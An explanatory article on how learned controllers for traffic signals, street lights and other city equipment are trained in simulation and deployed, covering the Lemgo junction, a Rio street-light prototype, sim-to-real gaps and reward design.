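# Safety and oversight of city infrastructure controllers trained in simulation

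## What a learned city controller is and how it reaches the street

Traffic signals, pumps, street lamps and chillers follow rules that turn sensor readings into commands. Engineers usually write these rules by hand. A learned controller is a rule that a computer has found by trying out commands in a simulated street or plant and keeping what scored well. It is often a neural network, a large formula with many numbers that training adjusts. After training, technicians copy the network onto a computer beside the real equipment, where its commands affect real people.

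Researchers use "controller" and "policy" for the rule itself. Traffic engineers use "controller" differently, and the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) reserves it for the hardware that determines how a signal responds to demand. "Signal computer" is a clearer name for that hardware, and a junction with a learned controller still has one.

### One junction in Lemgo

A well-documented example is at OWL322, a congested four-way junction in Lemgo, a medium-sized German town. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator and a first controller trained in it. A learned controller had run the real lights by August 2022, according to *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), a press release from Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, the research institute that led the project.

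In the 2021 design, the controller receives a list of numbers every second. For each incoming lane, the list gives the length of the queue, the number of vehicles approaching, their average speed and how long the first vehicle in line has waited. For each crosswalk, it gives how long the first pedestrian has waited. The remaining numbers show which phase the signals are in, which phase the controller last requested, and how long each has stayed the same. A phase is a combination of reds and greens that lets some traffic go while other traffic waits.

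The controller responds by requesting a phase. Traffic engineers had drawn up eight phases for OWL322, and the controller may request seven of them. The eighth, red for everybody, is used only as a safe transition between the others. The neural network therefore cannot create its own combination of greens. A separate program, written by traffic engineers, checks each request. If pedestrians have not yet had their minimum crossing time, the program ignores the request and holds the current phase. The one-second interval matches the usual processing time of German signal equipment.

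Other designs give the controller less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) fixes the order of four green phases at a simulated Kuwaiti junction. The controller decides once per green, choosing only how long it lasts, between 15 and 60 seconds, with three seconds of yellow after it. This limits how badly the controller can behave, because a red lasts only a little over three minutes even if every other phase runs to its maximum. A controller that picks phases freely could leave a quiet side street on red indefinitely unless another rule prevents it.

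### Four kinds of signal control

Fixed-time control follows a timetable, usually with different plans for different times of day. Actuated control adds detectors, which register waiting or approaching vehicles, and written rules that extend or end a green in response. SCOOT and SCATS, the two best-known conventional adaptive systems, use traffic models and detector data to keep recalculating the cycle length, each direction's share of green and the time lag between neighbouring junctions (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*). Learned control replaces the handwritten timing rule with a neural network that maps sensor readings directly to a phase or a green time.

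Three of the four respond to traffic, so nobody standing at the kerb could tell them apart. The label "AI" helps little. Lemgo uses two neural networks. One recognises cars, lorries, buses and two-wheelers in camera images (Müller, 2024, *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*), and the other picks the phases. A vendor could sell the first with an ordinary actuated program and truthfully call the product AI. Many products sold as AI signals come with no public account of a controller trained in simulation, so their track record is poor evidence about controllers trained that way.

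The distinction also matters for reading results. In simulation, Müller and colleagues cut the average vehicle wait to 37.9 seconds, compared with 96.1 for fixed rush-hour timings and 63.1 for a simple rule that always acted to shorten the queue immediately. They did not test against actuated control, which Kwesiga and colleagues identify as the prevailing practice and a comparison that many studies skip. Alsaqabi reported 34% less delay than an "actuated" controller, but that controller sets each green in proportion to the queue. This differs somewhat from the logic in most signal cabinets, which extends the green while vehicles keep arriving. A town whose actuated signals already work well should expect a smaller improvement than these figures suggest.

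### How a controller learns

The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process. It treats the junction as a sequence of steps. The *state* is everything about the junction at one moment that affects what happens next: every vehicle's position and speed, every driver's intended turn. The *observation* is the part that the sensors deliver. An *action* is a command, such as a phase request. The *transition* is the rule, partly chance, by which a state and an action lead to the next state. The *reward* is a number that scores the step, and at Lemgo in 2021 it was

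$$r_{t+1} = -\sum_{l}\left(\text{queue}_{l} + \alpha_{veh}\,\text{wait}^{veh}_{l} + \alpha_{ped}\,\text{wait}^{ped}_{l}\right)$$

with the sum running over lanes and crosswalks, and every quantity measured after the action. Fewer and shorter waits bring the number closer to zero. The weights were 1 for vehicles and 0.25 for pedestrians, applied after rescaling the quantities to a similar range. There is a policy choice sitting in that second coefficient, and Müller and colleagues point out that a congested city could raise it to discourage driving.

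Finally, the *discount factor* $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Training aims to maximize the expected value of $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$. The Lemgo team used 0.98 with one-second steps, so a queue 34 seconds from now counts about half as much as a queue now, and one a minute from now counts about 30% as much.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything that matters from the past. Papers often call the sensor readings "the state", which is convenient but slightly inaccurate. The simulated detectors at Lemgo reached back 45 metres on three approaches and 30 on the fourth, so two situations could give the controller identical readings even if one had a much longer queue beyond the detectors' range.

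Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error. The network starts by choosing actions more or less at random, the simulator simulates the results, and the training program adjusts the network so that actions that led to better rewards than expected become more likely. Müller and colleagues repeated this over 2,000 simulated rush hours of 70 minutes each. That is about 97 days of uninterrupted traffic, which a cluster of 32 processor cores ran in roughly 90 minutes. The same training on the street would take 2,000 afternoons, and the lights would be badly controlled on many of them. The team says it used a simulator because the method needs too much experience and because gathering it in public would impose unacceptable waits.

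Evolutionary training works on whole controllers. A program creates a batch of candidates, runs each through the simulator and gives it a single score for the complete run. It then discards the weak candidates and creates the next batch by copying, mixing and randomly altering the best. The method needs no reward at each step, so it is useful when the only sensible score comes at the end of a night or a storm, but it doesn't identify which commands helped. It also produces bad candidates, and each one has to run somewhere to be scored.

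### From the simulator to the cabinet

Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Whitepaper KI4LSA* (2023) describes the steps another town would have to take to follow Lemgo. First, cameras on the signal masts record how many vehicles of each type arrive and where they go. Engineers then build the junction in SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each vehicle individually, and calibrate the model by adjusting it until simulated traffic matches measurements. For the 2021 model, the team counted traffic in five-minute periods between 15:00 and 16:10 and turned the counts into arrival probabilities, so no two training runs were quite the same, although all were based on the same afternoon peak.

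A simulator can have a realistic map and realistic traffic counts but still model driving incorrectly. Alsaqabi is unusually open about this limitation in his Kuwaiti model, which uses real hourly counts and road geometry but keeps the software's default values for how fast a queue discharges when the light turns green. He did not check turning shares against observed ones, and his simulated drivers all have the same kind of car and never run a red light. The discharge rate probably matters most, because it determines how much green time a given queue needs.

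Training can produce a poor controller if it covers too few traffic patterns, or if the reward, even when it works as written, gives little weight to turns that few vehicles make. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one controller on a single pattern of origins and destinations and another on three. Both beat actuated control on the familiar pattern. On a very different one, the first controller caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left, while the second still did better on most movements. This was a hard test because actuated control had been retuned for the new pattern, but the junction was hypothetical and its driver behaviour uncalibrated. Even the second controller was slightly worse than actuated control for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour. Its reward added up delay over all vehicles, so a movement with few vehicles contributed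 little to the total.

The next step is testing, and it is an easy mistake to test a controller in the same simulator that trained it. Such a test can't show whether what the controller learned will work on real streets. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers in one simulated environment and ran them in a second, deliberately altered one. Performance fell whether the two differed in what the sensors reported, how the equipment carried out commands, how traffic moved or what the operator wanted. Both environments were simulated, so the sizes of those losses don't predict losses on any real street. A hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects a real signal computer to simulated traffic, can expose timing and communication faults that a purely simulated test misses.

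Installing the controller is mostly electrical and building work. The existing sensors at the OWL322 junction could not supply the data the network needed, so the team added cameras, radar and a computer in an extended cabinet. They could not pull new cables, so they used wireless links. The 60 GHz link kept dropping out, and Müller reports that 5 GHz was steadier. Each dropout matters because the network must receive the same list of inputs that it had in training. The signal computer must answer phase requests within a time limit and keep its safety logic separate from the choice of phase. Four of the five towns that examined a transfer had signals from other manufacturers, and nobody had tested the system with those. The controller takes over only after a test of the safety functions and formal acceptance.

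A learned controller does not necessarily keep learning in live operation. Alsaqabi froze his controller after training, so it reacts to the traffic in front of it but does not learn from it. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's white paper is a little inconsistent on this point. It lists independent adaptation to changing traffic among the benefits, but also warns that the controller responds optimally only to situations it has learned. It is safer to rely on the warning. If a school opens nearby and traffic changes permanently (engineers call such a lasting change drift), the controller may cope, or it may gradually get worse without any visible fault.

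The white paper recommends retraining for this reason, but the project developed no method for it beyond repeating the whole training sequence. The paper also predicts that every junction will need its own controller, because the layout affects so much of what the network learns. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) still lists unexpected demand and transfer to new road networks as open problems. Handwritten signal programs also become outdated, and all five towns confirmed that theirs do. However, a retrained controller may behave differently in situations that the old one handled well, so it has to be tested again.

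### What a bad command does in each sector

Traffic signals are only one kind of city equipment, and the damage a poor controller can do depends heavily on how much spare storage the system has. Tanks store water, walls store heat, and roads can hold queuing cars for a short time. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, and sites differ a lot.

| Sector | Bad command | Likely result | How quickly |
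|---|---|---|---|
| Road signals | Green too short, or one approach left on red | Long queues that block the next junction; pedestrians crossing on red | Minutes; seconds if conflicting greens ever appear |
| Street lighting | Lamps dimmed while someone is on the street | Drivers and walkers see less | At once, though injury takes a coincidence |
| Water and drainage | Pump stopped too long, or gate shut in a storm | Low pressure, flooding or sewage overflow | Minutes to hours; seconds for a pressure surge after an abrupt switch |
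| Heating and cooling | Plant held off, or switched on and off too often | Unsafe room temperatures; worn compressors | Often hours in a building, sooner in a data centre; wear builds over months |

An operator cannot step in when harm takes seconds, so protection has to come from a fixed automatic rule, like the one that refuses phase requests at Lemgo. When harm takes hours, an operator who is watching has time to act, but people may not connect slow harm with the controller. A compressor that fails in spring after a winter of needless switching looks as if it failed from age, and badly timed dimming can continue for weeks before anyone complains.

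Unlike a learned controller on a factory line, a city controller affects people who did not choose to take part. A driver who reaches OWL322 has not agreed to a trial and probably does not know that one is under way. A pedestrian who walks slowly has even less say over the crossing time.

Unlike a factory line, the service also usually cannot stop while engineers study a fault, because cars keep arriving at the junction and rain keeps entering the drains. If engineers take the learned controller out of service, something else must run the equipment immediately, normally a simpler fallback controller that is already trusted. The diagnosis then has to rely on whatever data the system saved, since the traffic or weather that exposed the fault may not return for months. It also needs people who understand the network, and Fraunhofer IOSB-INA found that none of the five towns had any artificial-intelligence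 expertise of its own.

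## A worked example: street lights trained in simulation and built on a bench

In a street-light experiment from Rio de Janeiro, Nascimento and Lucena (2018) used evolutionary training to find a controller for simulated lamps, then copied it onto three prototypes made from hobby electronics. Their paper, *Engineering Cooperative Smart Things based on Embodied Cognition*, includes the score, the finished network's weights and much of the device code, and the experiment is small enough to check with a pocket calculator, from the simulator to the finished device.

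### The simulated neighbourhood

The simulator has 18 street lights joined by 34 path segments. Ten people walk from four starting points to two destinations, and 20% of the lamps fail during the run. A walker cannot move if either the current position or the next one is completely dark, and walks slowly where the light is partial.

Each lamp can be off, dim or on, and every lamp runs a copy of the same neural network. The network has four inputs: the ambient light, whether the motion sensor has detected anyone, any radio message from another lamp, and whether the lamp was listening for messages a moment ago. Two intermediate units combine these into three outputs, which control the lamp's brightness, any message it sends and whether it listens next. The network has 14 adjustable numbers, called weights.

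The search for those weights used a genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary training. *GPT-in-the-Loop* (Nascimento, Alencar and Cowan, 2023) reports that it took 200 generations, each with 50 interactions with the simulated street. Nascimento and Lucena used a simulator because testing so many configurations on real devices could have damaged many of them and would have taken a long time. They don't say what damage they had in mind, and an LED on a hobby board is hard to damage. They acknowledge that training on the real device has the advantage of showing that the controller works there.

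### What the score trades

Each candidate's score, called its fitness, was:

$$\text{fitness} = 1.0\,P - 0.6\,T - 0.4\,E$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of people who arrive before the run ends, and $T$ and $E$ are total walking time and energy use, each as a percentage of its maximum. A one-point drop in $P$ cancels out a 2.5-point cut in $E$, and a one-point rise in $T$ cancels out a 1.5-point cut. With ten walkers, one person who doesn't arrive lowers $P$ by 10 points. A candidate would then have to cut $E$ by more than 25 points to improve its score, and by even more if the lost walker also adds to the walking time.

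The evolved controller had no such saving left to make. *Testing Self-Organizing Multiagent Systems* (Nascimento, Lucena and colleagues, 2019) includes a simulator log in which everybody arrives and the lamps use 22.4% of the maximum energy, so even switching every lamp off would not make up for one walker failing to arrive. The score protects people less well when the starting controller wastes energy. A candidate that cut energy from 60% to 20% could strand one walker in ten and still score higher.

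The score counts darkness only as delay, because simulated people stop where the light ends. Real people usually keep walking, and the score has no term for a fall or for a driver who doesn't see them.

### How the lamps came to signal

In an early version of the simulator no lamp ever failed, and evolution settled on controllers that left radio reception off. Messages used energy and brought no benefit. *Software Engineers vs. Machine Learning Algorithms* (Nascimento, Lucena and colleagues, 2018) puts the energy used at 0.1 units per message, out of a lamp's maximum of 1.1. If all 18 lamps had transmitted continuously, the score would have dropped by only about 3.6 points, but this small penalty was apparently enough to favour controllers that didn't use the radio. Once Nascimento and Lucena made some lamps fail, controllers that used the radio scored better, and signalling appeared although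 nobody had specified it.

A person cannot tell from the fourteen weights why a lamp came on, so the two researchers ran the evolved lamps in the simulator, logged each network's inputs and outputs, and derived rules of the form "if these inputs, then these outputs". They concluded from these rules that only lamps with broken bulbs send the message 0.5, and that a working lamp lights up when it receives that message or detects a person.

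The first conclusion needs some care because none of the network's four inputs indicates whether the lamp's own bulb has failed. A working lamp with the same readings would send the same message. In the simulator, broken lamps may have been the only ones that stayed in complete darkness.

### Checking the network by hand

The four printed rules and the printed weights should describe the same controller, which is easy to check. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In rule 7, the simplest case, all four inputs are zero, so both intermediate units give 0.5. The lamp output is $\sigma(1.7 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5) = \sigma(0.65) = 0.657$, and the listening output is $\sigma(-0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.5) = \sigma(-0.8) = 0.310$. The last two columns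 below come from the same arithmetic.

| Rule | Situation | Logged result | Lamp output | Listening output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Listening, half-light, no motion, no message | Lamp off, listen | 0.704 | 0.239 |
| 6 | Listening, half-light, motion, no message | Lamp dim, listen | 0.766 | 0.185 |
| 7 | Not listening, dark, no motion, no message | Lamp off, don't listen, send 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.310 |
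| 8 | Listening, dark, no motion, message of 0.5 | Lamp dim, listen | 0.711 | 0.229 |

The device code sets the lamp to off, dim or on by comparing the lamp output with two thresholds, whose values the paper omits. For the lamp, all four rules fit if the threshold between off and dim lies in the very narrow range from 0.704 to 0.711. With a threshold in the middle of that range, a light sensor that reads 0.42 where the simulator supplied 0.5 would change rule 5's "off" to "dim".

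The listening column doesn't fit the same kind of threshold. Rule 7 has the highest listening output of the four and is the only one in which the lamp does not listen, so "listen if the output is above the threshold" cannot reproduce both rule 5 and rule 7. Listening when the output is below the threshold would reproduce both, but the listing omits the line that would show which convention was used. A misprint in the weights is a less likely explanation, because the ten weights visible in the 2019 simulator log match the printed ones.

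Rule 8 matters most for the claim that the lamps signal to each other, but the numbers fit that claim poorly. Removing only the message raises the lamp output from 0.711 to 0.726, so the lamp would have come on anyway. Because a message slightly lowers the lamp output with these weights, it is hard to see how one lamp's message could switch on another. The listening setting has a much larger effect. In the dark, with no motion and no message, it raises the output from 0.657 to 0.726, which crosses the threshold. The evolved behaviour may be partly a one-bit memory rather than communication between lamps. This is a guess from 14 numbers, and the simulator may have processed the outputs in a way the paper doesn't describe.

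### Faults that a replay would catch

The printed listing also stores an incoming message as `receivedSignal`, but the network reads its radio input from `wirelessReceiver`. Nascimento and Lucena present the listing as the main parts of the code, so a line connecting the two variables may exist elsewhere. The listing may also differ from the code that ran. If neither is the case, no message ever reached the network on the device.

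Copies of the listing also differ. The web version, generated from the paper's source files, has the standard sigmoid and sensible code for the lamps. Text extracted from the PDF of Nascimento and Lucena has $e^{x}$ where the standard function has $e^{-x}$, and it repeats one LED's name where it should name the other. The extraction probably introduced these errors, but anyone who types a controller into a device by hand can make the same ones, so their effects are worth working out.

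The lost minus sign would keep the lamp output below 0.6 for every possible set of readings. The lamp threshold is near 0.71, so the lamp would never light. The LED error is harder to notice. Each prototype shows "on" with two lit LEDs and "dim" with one. Under the faulty code, "dim" after "off" leaves both LEDs dark, and "off" after "on" leaves one lit. The result depends on the previous command, so a test that tries each command once, from a fresh start, could miss one of these two failures.

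A replay test would find all of these. An engineer feeds the device the inputs from the simulator's log, in their original order, and compares its commands and the actual state of its lamps with the logged results. If light and radio each take three values, this controller has only 36 possible input combinations, and the device could work through them in 36 seconds at one per second. The Lemgo controller's queues, speeds and waiting times have far too many combinations to test in full, so a replay can only sample them.

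### Three prototypes on a bench

Each prototype consisted of an Arduino (a cheap programmable circuit board), a motion sensor with a range of about seven metres, a light sensor, a radio module and the two LEDs. Nascimento and Lucena set out three in a controlled space and compared their logs with the simulation. The real and simulated lamps behaved similarly, coming on when they detected a person or received a message other than zero. Nascimento and Lucena do not report how often the two agreed.

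The result is good evidence that a network evolved in a simulator can run on a small board and respond to real sensors, but much weaker evidence that the lamps cooperated. If the printed weights are right, a listening lamp in the dark comes on with or without a message. The obvious control would have been to repeat the test with the other radios switched off. The researchers could not be sure that a lamp was receiving the signal from its nearest neighbour, because the simulation specifies which lamps are next to each other, while a real radio receives whatever is in range.

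Timing also differed between the simulation and the bench. Real boards run on their own clocks, so a message can arrive just after the lamp has made its decision. Nascimento and Lucena saw no significant effect with three lamps, which they attributed to the small, controlled setup. Late or overlapping messages would be much more common on a street with dozens of lamps. Nascimento and Lucena named a trial with real street lights in a real neighbourhood as future work.

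### Whether the network was needed

Nascimento and colleagues later used the same simulator to compare the evolved controller with people. They asked 14 software engineers to write the lamp rules by hand for a run with a single walker. Three engineers scored higher than the evolved controller, the best with 62.88 against its 59.53, and six wrote rules that left the walker stranded. The team then tested every solution, unchanged, in a larger neighbourhood that neither the engineers nor the genetic algorithm had worked with. At night, only the evolved controller and one engineer's rules got the walker home.

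The evolved controller won that second round by 68.83 to 56.90, averaged over night, late afternoon and morning. Its lead came from the daytime, when the engineer's lamps stayed on. At night, when people need street lights, it narrowly lost, by 53.55 to 54.43. The engineer's lamps used about 51% of the maximum energy at night and the evolved ones 24%, but the walker under the evolved lamps took 61% of the maximum time against 42%, so the two differences nearly cancelled out. One walker on one route is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that machine learning produces more reusable controllers, although 13 of the 14 handwritten solutions did fail in the new neighbourhood.

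Five years later GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the rules instead. Nascimento, Alencar and Cowan gave it the engineers' task description, then the energy and walking-time results after each attempt. Its first rules scored 29.49 because they lit a lamp only for motion or a neighbour's message, which left the walker stranded in one of the three light conditions. The second set also kept lamps dim whenever it was dark, and scored 61.2. The third scored 62.44, and 71.42 in the unseen neighbourhood, beating the evolved controller in both cases. All three sets are if-else statements that a lighting engineer can read line by line. For a problem with four inputs, a neural network therefore offers little to make up for being so hard to inspect.

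### Testing, and a way back

Nascimento and Lucena wanted the system to retrain itself after installation, with a simulator automatically sending new weights to the lamps. They saw that this would need some form of "safe self-adaptation", in which a device avoids bad configurations or returns to an earlier one while it is running. The 2018 prototypes could not do either.

Later papers addressed parts of this. In *An IoT Analytics Embodied Agent Model based on Context-Aware Machine Learning* (Nascimento, Alencar and colleagues, 2018), the system stores earlier controllers and switches between them as conditions change, because retraining can make a controller worse at what it already did well. In the paper's example, which uses placeholder scores rather than measurements, lamps trained only in bright conditions do slightly worse in the morning after they are also trained for the night. Without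 a stored copy, the better morning controller would be lost. *A Reference Model for IoT Embodied Agents Controlled by Neural Networks* (Nascimento, Cowan and colleagues, 2021) diagrams the cycle, with an evaluation step that can trigger either new weights or a change of sensors and actuators.

The 2019 testing paper is the most practical of the follow-ups. Nascimento and colleagues had every simulated lamp publish a log entry for each action, while separate programs checked that the expected entries arrived in the right order and on time. They deliberately made some bulbs fail. A faulty lamp logged "switch light on", but the entry for its sensor detecting light never came, so the test failed at that step. The test of the whole neighbourhood also failed, because a walker had not arrived. Together, the two tests let engineers trace a walker's failure to arrive back to the faulty lamp.

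The pass mark for the whole neighbourhood was lenient. Everybody had to arrive and energy use had to stay below 70% of the maximum, but there was no limit on walking time. The evolved controller used 22.4% of the maximum, so it could have used three times as much energy and still passed. The team could not run these tests on the physical prototypes because it had not yet adapted them to publish logs.

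## Where the simulator and the street differ

A bench test of just three lamps revealed differences from the simulator in radio range and timing, and a busy junction has many more such differences. The sim-to-real gap is the difference these cause between a controller's performance in the simulator and on real equipment. Direct transfer means installing the controller without correcting for this gap. Al Rafi and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by the part of the Markov decision process they affect: observation, action, transition or reward.

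Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because of these errors in the simulator, so the errors do not simply average out. Müller and Sabatelli (2023), in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, warn that learning algorithms tend to exploit the faulty parts of a model. A handwritten signal plan tested in the same simulator is less exposed, because nobody has adjusted it over thousands of runs to fit the simulator's mistakes.

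### What the sensors miss

Müller and Sabatelli describe detection as a central difficulty because cameras lose accuracy in rain, snow and darkness. They show a picture from a rainy night in Lemgo in which the junction's camera failed to detect a car in plain view of the signals. Induction loops, the wire coils under the road that register vehicles above them, are generally accurate but deteriorate with age. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loops in which 25% delivered no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average, though these rates may be higher or lower for city loops.

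A dead detector often reports zero, which is also the reading for an empty lane. If this happened to one approach at Lemgo, the controller would receive a queue and waiting time of zero for as long as the fault lasted. It could keep that approach on red, and nothing in its input would show that drivers were waiting. Random noise is usually less harmful. A miscount of two cars may shift a green by a few seconds, but the next reading can correct it.

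Short-range detectors, like those modelled at Lemgo, miss the far end of a long queue. Video detectors cover roughly 60 metres back from the stop line, or about eight queued cars per lane, and most loop installations cover 35 metres or less. A simulator can supply the full count, and a controller trained on full counts may have learned to give long greens to queues that are too long for its street sensors to measure. Kwesiga and colleagues gave their controller the number of vehicles in every lane, assuming that video or connected cars could supply it, and left sensor faults to future work.

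### Commands that arrive late or not at all

In a simple simulator, a traffic signal switches to a requested phase immediately. A real signal must first complete a minimum green and a clearance period, and if it shows drivers a countdown, it must also wait for the countdown to end.

Suppose a controller chooses a command every 10 seconds based on the current queues, and each command takes effect 40 seconds later. A command chosen from the queues at 0 seconds then acts on the queues at 40 seconds, four decision intervals later.

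The table shows traffic at a hypothetical junction with two approaches. A car arrives on each approach every 5 seconds, cars pass through a green light at a rate of one every 2 seconds, and the controller always requests green for the longer queue. The example ignores yellow time.

| Time (seconds) | North queue | West queue | Green from this moment | New request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 9 | West | North |
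| 40 | 19 | 0 | North | North |
| 80 | 7 | 8 | North | West |
| 100 | 1 | 12 | North | West |
| 120 | 0 | 16 | West | West |

At 80 seconds the controller correctly requests green for the west, but the north keeps its green until 120. In the last 20 seconds of that green, five cars leave the north approach in time that could have served ten, while the western queue grows from 12 to 16. The rule is sensible, but it lacks information about commands that have been sent but not yet carried out, so identical queues can develop differently and the Markov assumption no longer holds. The Lemgo controller is partly protected because its inputs include the phase it last requested and how long that request has stood.

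Other commands never take effect. At OWL322, the priority green for left turns from the west can follow only the phase that serves the west alone, and only after several seconds. A controller trained in a simulator that lets any phase follow any other might request that green from any phase. The traffic engineers' program would then hold the current phase or move to the next permitted one. If the readings stayed the same, a controller that always gives the same output for the same input would repeat the refused request every second. At Lemgo, a maximum phase length ends such a deadlock. The controller there was also trained with the engineers' program in place, so its training included refused requests.

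Kwesiga and colleagues used action masking instead, which removes forbidden commands before the controller chooses. Their signal follows the usual American arrangement of eight phases in two rings, with a barrier that both rings must cross together. At each decision, a program works out which of the eight possible phase pairs the rules allow and hides the rest. This works only if the mask's rules match those in the signal cabinet, so a technician who changes a minimum green in the cabinet has to change it in the mask too.

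### Drivers, weather and worn equipment

In a transition error, the right command is carried out on time but has a different effect than it had in the simulator. For example, if simulated cars cross the stop line every 2 seconds, a 20-second green serves ten, but if real drivers on a wet road take 2.5 seconds each, it serves only eight. With ten arrivals per cycle, the queue grows by two cars each cycle and reaches 30 after 15 cycles. A controller that detects the queue may lengthen the green, but only if another approach has time to spare, so the same error can be harmless at noon and serious at 17:00.

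Müller and Sabatelli list many other things a traffic model can get wrong, including following distance, acceleration, vehicle length and drivers' willingness to force others to slow down. Models built from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, can have stop lines in the wrong place. Traffic volumes may come from old counts, or from Bluetooth surveys that estimate the number of cars by counting passing devices. *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025) adds that traffic simulation normally leaves out weather and lighting.

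Pumps and chillers behave less like their simulated versions as they wear. A worn pump moves less water at a given speed, so a controller that learned how long to run a new pump will stop a worn one too early. A controller that reads the tank level and runs the pump until the tank is full will still fill it, but filling will take longer and use more electricity.

### A test on unfamiliar traffic

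Changes in demand are also transition errors, because new cars arriving is part of how one traffic state leads to the next. The March 2026 study by Kwesiga and colleagues tested these changes in detail. Their simulated junction had two straight-ahead lanes in each direction on the main street, one on the side street, and separate left-turn lanes with their own green lights. They left out right turns.

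The team trained the study's two controllers for 5,000 simulated hours each, one only on traffic pattern A and the other on A, B and C. The team set the actuated timings for each test pattern with Synchro, a standard signal-timing program. On pattern A, the comparison with actuated control used ten two-hour runs and discarded the first 15 minutes of each. The distances in the table come from a similarity index, where 0 means the patterns are identical and larger numbers mean they differ more.

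| Test pattern | Distance from A | Distance from the nearest of A, B and C | Controller trained on A | Controller trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 11.1–30.0% less delay than actuated control, depending on the movement | 11.1–31.7% less |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Better than actuated control on most movements, but not westbound straight ahead | Much the same |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Uneven results, clearly behind the other controller on busy movements | Stronger on busy movements, slightly weaker on two quiet left turns |
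| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | Worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic | Better on most movements, slightly worse on two quiet left turns |

The study's abstract describes the controller trained on three patterns as "consistently outperforming" actuated control on very different traffic, but these results don't support so strong a claim. Pattern D was also closer to that controller's training data than the headline distance of 0.603 suggests, because the data included pattern B, which is only 0.349 from D. The experiment doesn't show how the controller would handle a pattern far from all three it trained on.

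The traffic levels also favoured adaptive control. Kwesiga and colleagues kept demand between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity, because below that range minimum green times determine most of the timing, and well above capacity both kinds of control run most greens to their maximum. A town would therefore see little or none of the 11 to 32% improvement late at night or in severe congestion.

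### What the score leaves out

A simulator that matched the street perfectly would remove the other three kinds of error but not reward error, which comes from the goal people gave the controller. The street-light score in Rio and the total delay that Kwesiga and colleagues used both leave out things a city cares about.

Suppose 60 cars an hour turn left from a side street and 600 go straight on the main road. Making each left-turning driver wait another minute adds 3,600 vehicle-seconds of delay an hour, and saving each main-road driver six seconds removes the same amount. A controller scored on total delay would get the same score with or without this change, and if the saving were seven seconds, it would score better by making the left-turning drivers wait. Many residents of the side street would object, and a city could reasonably agree with them.

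Mirbakhsh and Azizi (2024), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal's Safety and Efficiency Improvement by Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added traffic conflicts and carbon dioxide to the reward at a simulated junction in Changsha, China. They report over 16% fewer conflicts and 4% lower emissions, with waiting times only 0.64% longer than under a learned controller trained for efficiency alone. These results come from a single simulated junction and may not hold on real streets. The study counted a conflict when a car closed too fast on the car ahead, so the figure covers neither pedestrians nor crossing traffic. A reward can include only what the simulator represents, and crashes are especially hard to simulate.

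### Why simulated streets have few crashes

SUMO, the simulator behind the Lemgo, Kwesiga and many other studies, moves each car with a car-following model, a formula that sets a driver's speed from the gap to the car ahead. Its default descends from the model in Krauß (1998), in *Microscopic Modeling of Traffic Flow*, a thesis on collision-free vehicle dynamics. The model lets a driver choose only speeds that satisfy

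$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau \;\le\; \frac{V^2}{2B} + g$$

where $v$ is the driver's speed, $b$ the car's braking deceleration and $\tau$ the time that passes before it brakes. $V$ and $B$ are the speed and braking deceleration of the car ahead, and $g$ is the gap between them. The left side is the distance the driver needs to stop, and the right side is the distance available if the car ahead brakes to a halt.

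Suppose two cars with equal brakes are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. With $\tau$ at one second, the rule requires a gap of at least 13.9 metres. The default simulated driver never looks away from the road, but a real driver who keeps that gap and looks at a phone for two seconds travels 27.8 metres before braking, and hits the car ahead if it has braked hard.

Erdmann and Wagner (2025) explain in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model* that the model's original guarantee against crashes holds only if the simulation step is no longer than $\tau$, the following car brakes no harder than the one ahead, and every car starts at a safe speed. Erdmann and Wagner, who helped build SUMO, call freedom from crashes a "show-stopper" for modelling traffic safety. Users can add errors in how drivers judge gaps and speeds, but a realistic safety model still needs considerable work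 because researchers can observe a driver's reaction but not the misjudgement behind it.

A learned signal controller can create danger without showing conflicting greens. It might end a green just as a fast group of cars arrives, or keep pedestrians waiting until some of them cross on red. With SUMO's default drivers, neither is likely to cause a crash, so training does little to discourage them. The *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (2024) similarly notes that a simulation can't show whether an automated car would have avoided an accident if its model rules out accidents beforehand.

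Collisions can still occur in SUMO through bugs, network problems or deliberate settings. The manual page *Safety* describes how the program handles them. By default, SUMO registers a collision when the gap between two cars on the same stretch of road falls below a set minimum, normally 2.5 metres. It then moves the rear car to the next stretch of its route, which the manual calls teleporting. It checks for collisions inside junctions only if the user enables this, and a collision between a car and a pedestrian produces only a warning.

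A real rear-end crash blocks a lane, but a simulated one removes a car from the queue and lets it continue its trip. If the reward counts only queues and waiting, the crash slightly improves the score. With default drivers, crashes are probably too rare for this to matter. A team that adds careless drivers to make training more realistic should also change what happens after a crash, or it may reward the crashes it wanted to discourage.

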